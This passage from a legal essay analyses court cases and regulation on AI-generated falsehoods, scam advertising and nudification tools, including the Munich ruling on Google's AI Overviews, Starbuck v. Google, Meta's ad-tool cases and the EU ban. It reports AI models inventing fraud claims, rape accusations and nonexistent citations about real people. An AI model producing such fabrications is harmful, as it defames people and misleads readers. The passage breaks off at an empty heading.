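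In 2019 the Court held that the special rules on sensitive data apply to search engines only when somebody asks for removal, so search engines do not have the duty of advance checking that the Court later imposed on Russmedia. In the same year it held that EU law requires a search engine to remove results from its versions for EU countries, but not worldwide. In 2022 it held that a person who says a page is false must give evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate, but does not first need a judgment against the website.

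The colleague has a strong case under these rules, because she is a private person and the picture is false. She would have to show that it is a fake, perhaps by producing the original photograph. Removing the search result would leave the gallery's page online, and people could still find it by searching for something other than her name. But it would hide the picture from an employer or neighbour who searches for her name, and it works even if nobody can identify the gallery's owner.

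People outside Europe can also use Google's own process for reporting intimate images. In July 2024 the company announced that when it grants a request to remove a fake sexual image, it will also try to remove duplicates and filter explicit results from similar searches about the same person. It also said it would lower the ranking of sites from which it had removed many such pages. These measures go further than *Google Spain* in that the victim does not have to find every copy.

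### Two false answers about a publisher

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints. Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to searches for its name. In January 2026, searches for the two terms together produced two AI Overviews, summaries that Google generates with its model and displays above the links. One began, in the English translation of the Munich Regional Court I's judgment (2026), "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". Together, the overviews described subscription traps, bills for telephone calls that never took place and frequent changes of name. One also included advice not to pay unjustified demands.

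The model had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

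The publisher and one of its subsidiaries asked for a preliminary injunction, and LG München I (2026) granted most of it on 28 May. German law distinguishes a *direct interferer*, whose own conduct violates somebody's rights, from an *indirect interferer*, who only contributes to another person's violation. A court can order either to stop without finding fault. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated search engines as indirect interferers in 2018, so Google had to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation. The Federal Court reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, that checking every page was practically impossible, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages.

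The Munich judges found that none of these reasons applied to an AI Overview. People can navigate the internet with links alone, and Google can check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages the model relied on. The overview also had its own wording, headings and advice, and most importantly, it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Because Google had introduced the model and alone could influence its algorithms, the judges found it responsible for the result as a direct interferer.

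They also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for false statements that took some work to disprove.

Google replied that sensible users know that AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The court rejected this, comparing the overview to a headline on a newspaper's front page. German courts allow people to sue over a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers never open the paper. An overview also makes sense by itself, and the two in this case gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This is a strong answer, since Google offers the summaries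 to save people the trouble of reading the sources.

### How far the ruling goes

The judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview begins as soon as it appears or only when somebody complains, because the publisher had complained twice. They rejected the rule that Google need act only on *obvious* violations. In 2013 the Federal Court held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own, but that Google normally had to act only after learning of a violation. An appeal court could adopt the same compromise for overviews.

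The court also held that Google could not rely on the Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts. This had limited effect in this case, because the publisher was not asking for damages and Article 6 lets courts order even an exempt host to end an infringement. It would matter much more to a claimant seeking compensation.

Google could invoke freedom of expression, but the court gave its interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. Offering AI search was mainly a business activity, and the opinion rested on a nonexistent connection between companies. Security Management (2026) overstates the ruling when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free speech protection.

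Google had to show that factual claims damaging a reputation were true. It pointed to angry customer reviews, but the judges held that reviews by unknown people did not prove what they alleged, and that Google had made such claims its own by writing new statements based on them. The ruling therefore covers overviews that state other people's unproven accusations as fact, as well as those that invent claims.

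The publisher lost on two points. It had not disproved the claim that it worked with a debt collector, and the court did not consider that claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The court also refused to ban the statement that the publisher sold subscriptions dishonestly, because it found that neither overview contained it. This reasoning is hard to follow, since the last line of the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, warns of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way.

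Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to Security Management. In a statement also reported in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company said that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That is a fair description of the feature's purpose, but these two overviews contained claims that the web pages did not.

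In an earlier German case, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a wrong overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the claim because the overview in question was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

### Berlin: a new format for search results

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court, took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company argued that Google was using its trade marks when AI Overviews and the conversational "AI Mode" named cheap imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court rejected the application because a company uses a mark only if it controls the use and makes it part of its own commercial communication. Google does not sell perfume, and the court thought it far-fetched that users would connect Google's search service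 with the products named in the results.

The judges went further than they needed to and wrote that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google has no decisive influence on an overview's content, because it depends on what third parties have published.

The law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the two judgments need not conflict, since the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources and the Munich texts did not. That explains the different outcomes, but the reasoning still conflicts, because the Munich court found that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found that Google had no real influence on the answer. The Munich view is more convincing for false statements, because no third party had published what the model wrote about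 Verlagshaus24. The Berlin judgment still helps Google where an overview accurately repeats a harmful page, at least until a higher court rules.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google for $15 million in Delaware in October 2025. He had already sued Meta over statements by its chatbot, and Meta settled and hired him as an adviser. Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 false statements from between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Most came from Gemma, a model that Google releases for developers, and most of the others from its main chatbot, Gemini. Among other things, the models wrote that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and had shot a man in the leg. They cited articles that did not exist, some of them attributed to real journalists.

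In December 2023 Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, linked Starbuck to a white supremacist, and he uses that episode as evidence that Google knew about the problem. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025) reports that Google's first public reply was that the issues mostly concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023. That reply does not answer the claims he is suing over, because none of the 22 statements came from Bard.

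On 24 July 2026 the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) refused to dismiss the case. She did not find that Google had defamed anybody. At this stage a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, which is easier to satisfy than the federal requirement that a claim be "plausible". She rejected all three of Google's arguments.

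*Publication.* A defamatory statement must reach somebody other than its victim. Google said that Starbuck had not identified any readers. He described a woman who asked him about assault allegations after a member of her mothers' group had looked up his "biography" on Google's AI, and a stranger who believed he had been at the riot. He also relied on a Gemini response saying that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not argue that the model habitually produced falsehoods and then rely on its figure. Adams replied that it was at least possible that Gemini tracked its users and had reported the number correctly. That is very unlikely, because a chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations. The encounters with the two strangers are much better evidence, but Starbuck's lawyer accepted at the hearing that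 the strangers would have to be found and questioned later.

*Actual malice.* Under the First Amendment, a public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, this must be true of the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck's lawyers had written to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, the second time two days before the first of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but they could have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. She also allowed Starbuck to rely on an answer in which Gemini described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. She called that theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had gathered evidence.

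*Damages.* Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of actual harm. Adams held that his fear of attack, against a background of death threats, was enough under both Tennessee and Delaware law, so she did not have to choose which state's law applied.

Google had relied heavily on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Adams distinguished that case because the court there had evidence about ChatGPT's warnings to users and how the recipient understood the false statement. Starbuck's case had no such record yet, so Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

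For this motion, Google assumed that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Google did not raise Section 230 in its three arguments, and Adams did not mention it in her opinion, so the case does not yet help settle whether the section covers AI outputs. Google may still raise it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams left the "first-of-their-kind issues" undecided.

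### Who prompted the model?

According to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and had not named anyone who was actually misled. TechYes, in *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, quotes Google's phrase "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and notes that Starbuck does not identify his prompts. His lawyer called Google's argument a falsehood and victim blaming.

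The argument combines three points that a court should consider separately. If Starbuck was the only person who saw an output, it was not published to a third party, even if he did little to provoke it. If he steered the model towards an accusation, the output is weaker evidence of what ordinary users were reading. And if he asked for fiction, no reasonable reader would take the result as fact. A plaintiff therefore needs to show the prompt as well as the answer, and that someone else received the same or a similar statement in circumstances where they could take it seriously.

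His complaint includes only part of this. It quotes a neutral question, whether he had "been accused of sexual assault", which Gemma answered with an invented accuser and a police report. Another question, about how many victims he had, was more leading because it assumed there were some. The complaint attributes the queries on 15 August to a third party but does not quote them. Google probably has records of at least some of these exchanges, so it may be able to prove misuse if it happened.

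The audience matters more than the label "developer tool", because a programmer testing Gemma expects mistakes and a mothers' group reading a biography does not. Blackburn, a US senator about whom Gemma also generated a false rape accusation, told Google that its distinction between consumer products and developer models did not justify the output. She pointed out that Gemini did not produce the accusation when asked the same question, which showed that Google could prevent it. But Starbuck's list includes several accusations from Gemini, so Google's main product was not reliable either.

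German judges have begun to distinguish provoked outputs from unprovoked ones. In 2025 another chamber of the Munich court held the operators of a language model liable for copyright infringement in its outputs, and an appeal went to Munich's higher regional court. According to the summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian legal database, the chamber reasoned that the operators control the infringing act, and that control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts. Under that test, the Verlagshaus24 searches did little or nothing to provoke the output, because Google itself had suggested the word "scam". Starbuck's question about accusations also looks like a simple prompt, but a long conversation designed to make Gemini produce a confession would not.

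### When the falsehood is deliberate

Both cases concern mistakes by a model, and no user is thought to have requested a lie in order to spread it. Starbuck suspects Google of attacking him deliberately, while Google alleges that he provoked the errors himself. The colleague's situation is different because the man knew exactly what he wanted the AI to produce.

The Munich court's reasons for treating an overview as Google's own statement would partly apply here. A model that draws a naked body adds something that was not in the photograph, just as the overview added a connection that was not in the linked pages, and the provider controls the model in both cases. But a German court might find that the man had taken control of the act by asking for this exact picture. The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker, because she can sue him, at least in theory.

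The defence that users can check the sources would help a company that makes fake nudes even less. A sexual picture can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows that a model made it, so a warning label would not undo the harm. Disclaimers matter more for written lies, such as a false accusation of fraud, which do harm because people believe them. Suppose the man asks a chatbot for a false news report that the colleague stole from her employer, and posts it. The chatbot's statement did not deceive him, and the harm came from his post. American law can hold the first publisher of a libel responsible for repetition that it had reason to expect, but the colleague would struggle to use that rule because the first reader had asked for the lie. She might do better to sue over the design of the product, an approach discussed with the proposed duties of care.

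The argument from notice, by contrast, applies well to the colleague's case. She is not a public figure, so in most American states she would need to prove only negligence. A provider that ignored her complaint while its service kept making false statements about her would be in a weak position.

If the man posts his false report on several sites, a search for the colleague's name could produce an AI overview that presents the theft as fact. He is responsible for the posts. The Munich judges' treatment of the customer reviews suggests that Google would also be liable for the overview, at least if it left the text up after she complained.

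## Advertisements for nudify apps and deepfake scams

In the invented example, the advertising network helps the gallery site earn an income and helps the man find the AI service. The network earns money from each advertisement it places, whereas a search engine earns nothing from the gallery for listing its page. American courts have still usually given paid advertisements the same Section 230 protection as unpaid posts, and plaintiffs suing Meta and Google have been looking for exceptions.

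### From upload to payment

In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz ran advertisements on Facebook and Instagram asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, or more than 14,000% a year, although Meta bans get-rich-quick offers. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints his account of the test with the pair's other reporting on Meta.

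An advertiser needs little more than a name and a date of birth to open an account with Meta. He uploads pictures and text and chooses the countries where the advertisement will run, and Meta's software may offer to generate other versions. Automated systems then check the advertisement against Meta's rules. Horwitz's advertisements began to pass this review within 20 minutes.

Before advertisers compete in an auction for space in people's feeds, Meta's systems estimate how likely each one is to be committing fraud. The auction matches advertisements with the users most likely to respond, and Meta decides the size and position of each advertisement. It relies on data about users from its own services and from millions of other websites that carry its tracking code, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), which six consumer and advocacy groups filed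 in August. Meta keeps the advertiser's money. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.36 billion.

Horwitz's advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and brought him over three dozen inquiries, including one from a man who had been up all night looking for work. His test was not quite typical because he bought the advertisements through resellers whose accounts have extra protection from Meta's enforcement. He found that Meta's systems often shut down an ordinary advertiser's suspect advertisements immediately.

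Meta's software examines advertisements before anyone sees them, assesses the advertisers and picks the audience, whereas a forum may never look at the posts it stores. Meta could also ask advertisers for identification. In a negligence case, these facts would help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable and that Meta could have prevented it. They matter little under Section 230 unless Meta also helped to create the advertisement.

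### CrushAI

The CrushAI websites use a single photograph of a real person to make a fake video of them undressing or to show them in sexual poses. In June 2025, Indicator, whose researchers helped expose the network, reported that the network had placed thousands of advertisements on Meta's services in a year. 404 Media's *Meta Sues Nudify App That Keeps Advertising on Instagram* also reported thousands, and Quartz's *Meta sues AI-powered 'nudify' app* reported that thousands got past Meta's moderation in early January 2025 alone.

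Meta's own count was much higher. It sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong on 12 June 2025. *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, cites the complaint's figure of more than 87,000 advertisements, placed through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages. The difference is not surprising, because outsiders depend largely on Meta's public library of advertisements, while Meta has the records of every account. The larger figure helps Meta portray Joy Timeline as a determined cheat, but it also counts advertisements that Meta's review let through.

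Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) explains that advertisers of these apps use harmless pictures to get past its nudity detection and set up new web addresses when it blocks the old ones. Meta said it had built software to recognise these advertisements even when they contain no nudity, and to find copies of those it had removed. It had also shared more than 3,800 web addresses of offending apps and sites with other technology companies since March, and had broken up four networks of accounts since January.

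A week after Meta sued, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies to CrushAI and to a similar app, Crushmate. Crushmate's listings in Google's and Apple's app stores described it as a chat companion offering emotional support, while its advertisements on social media offered fake nudes of real women. A judgment against Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company Meta sued, would not bind the others. Neither Meta nor Joy Timeline appears to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. Since Meta sued, the EU and Minnesota have banned the tools themselves.

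The lawsuit is meant to stop Joy Timeline advertising on Meta's services, so it offers nothing to the women in the pictures. The colleague would have a hard case against the advertising network for promoting the tool that the man used. She would have to show that he found the service through the network's advertisement and that the network knew what it was promoting. The advertisement doesn't show her, and if the service supplied it, Section 230 probably bars a claim that the network should have refused it. Meta's public statements about repeated evasion could help to prove knowledge, but only if her case survived the Section 230 defence.

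### What Meta's staff knew about scams

The same system carries investment scams that use AI-made likenesses of well-known people. On 6 November 2025 Reuters published Horwitz's report on internal Meta documents. In late 2024 staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products. Staff also estimated that Meta showed scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. These estimates are not specific to deepfakes, though staff counted false endorsements by public figures among the advertisements with the highest legal risk.

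Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win ad auctions, which staff called "penalty bids". If the predictions were accurate, nine in ten advertisers rated at 90% were committing fraud, and Meta still sold them ads. A lower threshold would have banned more honest businesses, which is a fair reason to set it above 50% but not obviously as high as 95%.

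Meta was even more lenient with big advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight reports of financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports may reflect fewer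 scams, but users may also have stopped reporting them. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

The figures for China are better evidence that Meta could have prevented some of the harm. In 2024 a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue in about six months. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for more effort against scams worldwide, including in China.

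### Which claims survive Section 230

Christopher Calise paid for a car engine kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen bought her toddler a toy that looked nothing like the picture. Both had seen the products advertised on Facebook, and in 2021 they sued Meta, alleging that it sought out advertisers it knew were scammers. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Nelson, 2024), the Ninth Circuit held that courts must examine the duty behind each claim separately, asking where it comes from and what it would require the company to do. Section 230 bars the claim if the duty comes from the company's role as a publisher or would require it to monitor other people's content.

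Three of the five claims failed this test. The negligence claim would have required Meta to vet advertisements, and the unfair competition claim was about publishing them. The unjust enrichment claim sought the money Meta had earned from the scams, and Nelson reasoned that Meta could avoid having to return such profits only by vetting its advertisers. So the income that distinguishes an advertising network from an ordinary host did not change the outcome.

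The two contract claims survived. Facebook's terms told users that it would "take appropriate action" if it learned of harmful conduct, and its standards said that it removed fraudulent content. A company that makes an enforceable promise owes a duty because of that promise, whether or not it is also a publisher. The court took this reasoning from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 case similar to the colleague's. Barnes's former boyfriend had put nude photographs of her on Yahoo profiles in her name, and Yahoo promised to remove them but did not. She could not sue Yahoo for carelessly failing to remove them, but she could sue it for breaking a promise on which she had relied. If an employee of the social network emails the colleague a promise to remove the fake, that email could help her bring the same kind of claim.

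Nelson also wrote a separate opinion questioning the precedents he had just applied. He thought Congress had probably meant the common-law rule for distributors, such as bookshops, to apply online. He argued that protecting companies that knowingly profit from unlawful content encourages them to ignore it. His view would revive the argument that Zeran lost against AOL, but it is not binding.

On remand, Judge Jeffrey White held in September 2025 that Meta's promises were unambiguous and that the clause limiting its liability was unconscionable. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users, because California law generally does not let people recover purely financial losses for negligence. Nelson had hinted that this kind of claim might avoid Section 230. In January 2026 White gave Meta permission to seek an early appeal, and the case is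 back before the Ninth Circuit.

Meta argues there that the sentences the plaintiffs rely on describe a general monitoring policy, not an obligation. Goldman shares some of Meta's doubts in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*. He suggests that the terms may only reserve Meta's right to act, and that a judge who decides what was "appropriate" is reviewing editorial decisions that Section 230 was meant to protect. Meta had blocked the advertiser who cheated Calise, but the advertiser returned under another name. Tech Justice Law and its allies answer that Meta wrote "will" and gave concrete examples of what it would do. Another judge in the same district, Richard Seeborg, read Meta's terms as merely aspirational in March 2026, so the appeal should settle a disagreement between judges. The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on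 the wording, but a jury may still find that Meta kept a promise as loose as "appropriate action" simply by removing a large number of advertisements.

Suing over a company's promise does not always get a plaintiff past Section 230. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over "pig butchering" apps in Google's Play store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. In these scams the swindler spends weeks winning the victim's trust before proposing an investment. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised the store as safe, but the judge held that Section 230 barred their claims and gave them leave to amend the complaint. The ruling is unhelpful to Baltimore, Virginia and Oregon, whose cases against the companies behind Grok also rest on the companies' claims about safety. One way to reconcile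 it with *Calise* is that a contract can oblige a company to do something, whereas a general claim that a store is safe is false only because of other people's apps, and Google could have made it true only by policing them. The Grok plaintiffs can respond that much of what made X's promises false came from the companies' own model.

A claim may be stronger if it is based on a company taking a share of the money. MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025) reports that Judge Edward Davila allowed most state consumer protection claims over casino-style games to proceed against the three companies in 2025. In its appeal, Meta (2026) describes the ruling as split, with Section 230 covering hosting and promoting the games but not processing players' purchases. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in 2019, when it let Santa Monica bar rental websites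 from processing bookings for unregistered homes.

This is little help against most scam advertisements, because the victim pays the swindler directly and Meta receives only the advertiser's fee. It could help the colleague against the ad network that pays the gallery. She might avoid Section 230 by suing over the payments alone, because sending money to a website is not publishing its pictures. She would still need to prove that the network knowingly gave the gallery substantial help. Placing advertisements on an ordinary website would not prove that, but paying the gallery for months after receiving a letter that identified it and the fake might be enough.

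### When the network's own tools write the advertisement

This changes if Meta helped create the advertisement. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, learned in 2019 that Facebook advertisements were using his name and face to sell fraudulent investments, including cryptocurrency. He complained to the company several times and wrote an open letter to Zuckerberg. A state court dismissed his lawsuit in 2022, mainly under Section 230. Judge Pitts, who is also hearing the Grok class action, allowed much of an amended version to proceed in June 2024, two weeks after *Calise*.

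The difference lay in the allegations. Calise and Groschen alleged that Meta solicited and assisted advertisers, which the Ninth Circuit considered neutral because honest businesses got the same help. Forrest alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched pictures, text and sound, used generative AI to find the version people were most likely to click on, and so decided what the finished advertisement looked like. Pitts held that he could not decide from the complaint whether such tools had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal. He let the claims for negligence and for the use of Forrest's likeness proceed. Goldman objects in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that the complaint never clearly explained what Meta had added.

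Meta is now less likely to win on that question. On 10 August 2026 Pitts found that the company had been grossly negligent in failing to keep data on how it had altered the advertisements. Where the record of what users saw is incomplete, the court will assume that every alteration Meta's systems prepared for an advertisement was used in it. Meta may not argue that Forrest failed to prove something that the lost data would have shown. Forrest must still connect the alterations to the fraud, and a changed background colour would not be enough. The ruling also gives other companies a reason to keep records of what their tools add.

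*Bouck v. Meta* gives more detail about what such tools write. The plaintiffs had joined WhatsApp investment groups after seeing advertisements in which Kevin O'Leary, a television investor, and Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, appeared to promote them. The shares they bought through the groups became almost worthless. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes three tools named in the complaint. Flexible Format chooses the layout and placement, Dynamic Creative recombines the advertiser's own pictures and text, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new pictures and text. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the advertisements featuring Subramanian.

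Judge Seeborg drew on Horwitz's experiment, in which Horwitz typed only his question about weekly returns and Advantage+ added an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". In the extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Seeborg reasoned that the swindler supplied the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". This fits the material contribution test well. "Proven system" is a false statement of fact that the advertiser never made, so the tool changed the advertiser's message, much as the editor in Kozinski's example did by deleting "not". A tool that only enlarged the advertiser's text would not meet the test, and Dynamic Creative falls somewhere in between.

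On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about a very similar scheme. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms amplified the advertisements. He held that the targeting tools were neutral about content and that the swindlers alone had chosen whose likeness to use and what to claim (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Under his rulings, a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it chooses who sees an advertisement but can lose it when it writes the text.

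Without that protection, Meta could be liable for aiding and abetting fraud, but the plaintiffs had to show that it knew of the particular scheme. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because Meta's review system had approved advertisements that were absurd on their face. Meta replied that software had reviewed them, an answer he found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. Tushnet objects that this penalises a company for having automated review instead of none, a problem similar to the one Prodigy faced in 1995. The objection is good when the only evidence is a routine check, but weaker when a company's own system has rated an advertiser as probably fraudulent and charged it more, as Meta's documents describe.

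The *Bouck* plaintiffs then lost because they had argued that Meta helped to create the false advertisements, the same argument that had earlier saved their case. A 1998 federal statute bars most class actions under state law over false statements connected with the purchase of listed shares. In June 2026 Seeborg reasoned that if the plaintiffs were right, the case was about Meta's own misstatements to investors and the statute applied. A judge in the same district dismissed two similar cases in July. This obstacle applies only to investors in such shares, so it should not affect Forrest, who is suing over the use of his own face, or a woman whose picture an advertising tool had turned into a nude.

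### Neutral networks and fraud losses in Europe

In *Google France* (2010), the owners of Louis Vuitton and other brands complained that Google sold their trade marks as keywords, so that a search for the brand could bring up advertisements for imitations. The CJEU held that Google could use the hosting safe harbour unless it had played an active role in the advertisements. Charging a fee, setting the payment terms and matching keywords to searches did not make Google active. Any role it had in writing the commercial message or selecting the keywords would be relevant, and the Court left the French courts to assess that.

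A tool that writes ten versions of an investment offer clearly helps write the message. The European test also covers tools that an American court might consider neutral, because the Court held in *L'Oréal* that a marketplace becomes active by optimising the presentation of sellers' offers or promoting them. The June 2026 ruling on hosts whose algorithms decide what reaches the public supports the same reading, since an advertising auction also decides which advertisements reach the public. If the network loses the safe harbour, the victim of a deepfake endorsement might rely on national law on fraud or personal image, or on data protection law, including the *Russmedia* duties if the advertisement reveals sensitive information such as details of a person's sex life.

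The Digital Services Act adds duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Under Article 26, an online platform must label each advertisement, say who it is for and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons a user is seeing it. Platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data, or by profiling children at all. The largest platforms and search engines must also keep a public archive of advertisements for a year after they last appeared, and cover their advertising systems in their annual risk assessments. These rules do little against a scammer who gives a false name, because Article 26 does not expressly require the platform to check it. A network that only places advertisements on other companies' sites may not be an online platform.

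Public archives can also mislead. In 2024 Meta staff identified the words and celebrity names that Japanese users, including regulators, were searching for in its Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Meta correctly points out that this removed the advertisements from Facebook and Instagram as well as from the library, but it also meant that the sample regulators were checking contained fewer scams than other advertisements did. In December 2025 a European Commission spokesman told Reuters that the Commission had asked Meta how it manages the risks from scam advertisements, and that there were "doubts about compliance".

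Taiwan went further and required the large platforms to verify every advertiser. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines, $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, could exceed its profits there. The government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and impersonations by 94%, while Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore found an immediate drop of up to 29%. The government's figures cover a longer period and also reflect a scanning system and a reporting portal. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta showed the blocked advertisements more often. Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue in lost sales. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so a large network can evidently bear the cost.

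In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a payment services regulation that would shift part of the loss from scams to platforms. A bank that has refunded a defrauded customer will be able to claim the money from a platform that received a report of the fraudulent content and did not remove it. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms and search engines will have to show that they are authorised to offer them. Banks cannot use the regulation yet, because it has a transition period of well over a year. Meta's staff had estimated that rules making the company liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. The agreed version should cost less, because platforms are liable only for content that has been reported to them.

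That dependence is a weakness because, if a tool can turn one scam into 86 variations, a bank that reported the first may have to argue about whether the platform also knew of the other 85. Checking advertisers' authorisation before publishing their ads should stop more of these scams, though a swindler can try to avoid the check by advertising free trading lessons instead of an investment. The regulation covers payment fraud, so it does not help the women whose pictures users upload to an advertised nudification tool.

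## The EU and Minnesota bans on nudification tools

The women in those pictures have more to gain from laws against the tools themselves. Minnesota has had such a law since 1 August 2026, and the European Union since 2 December. The surge of Grok images in January 2026 increased support for both laws. Both place the duty on the company that offers the tool, so a regulator can act before anyone has posted a picture.

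### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans practices that the EU considers too harmful, such as the social scoring of citizens. The EU added two more in July 2026, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces their text. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Nobody may place either kind of system on the EU market, put it into service or use it.

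The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant mainly to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow. The European Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies then had until 2 December to change their systems.

Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the particular picture the system makes. The colleague in the invented example did not give such consent by posting an ordinary photograph of herself on social media. Consent is irrelevant under point (bb), which also covers wholly synthetic material.

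The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban in point (ba), defines intimate parts as the genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover a realistic picture that shows none of these and no sexual activity, even if the person in it is barely dressed. Many of Grok's bikini pictures would therefore remain lawful under this rule, as they would under the Take It Down Act.

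"Realistic" refers to the person, not the scene, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of the colleague standing on the moon but not a cartoon of her. It applies even if viewers can tell the picture is fake. In Britain, SpaceX's defence against Jess Asato relies on viewers being able to tell.

Under Article 5(1b), a system does not "manipulate" intimate material if it leaves the exposure and the sexual activity unchanged. The preamble's examples are changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the brightness. The exception is sensible for ordinary photo editors, but it leaves a gap. A man with a real nude photograph of a former partner could use an editor to change the background to her office, and the company behind the editor would not have broken this rule. He would still be liable under other laws if he published the result.

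The preamble also excludes virtual fitting rooms and medical software, as long as they expose nothing intimate or the person has consented. In an emergency, doctors may use such systems on a patient who cannot consent. The exceptions for child abuse material are much narrower. They cover police work where national law allows it, and testers who try to make a system produce such material to check its safeguards.

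### When a provider breaks the ban

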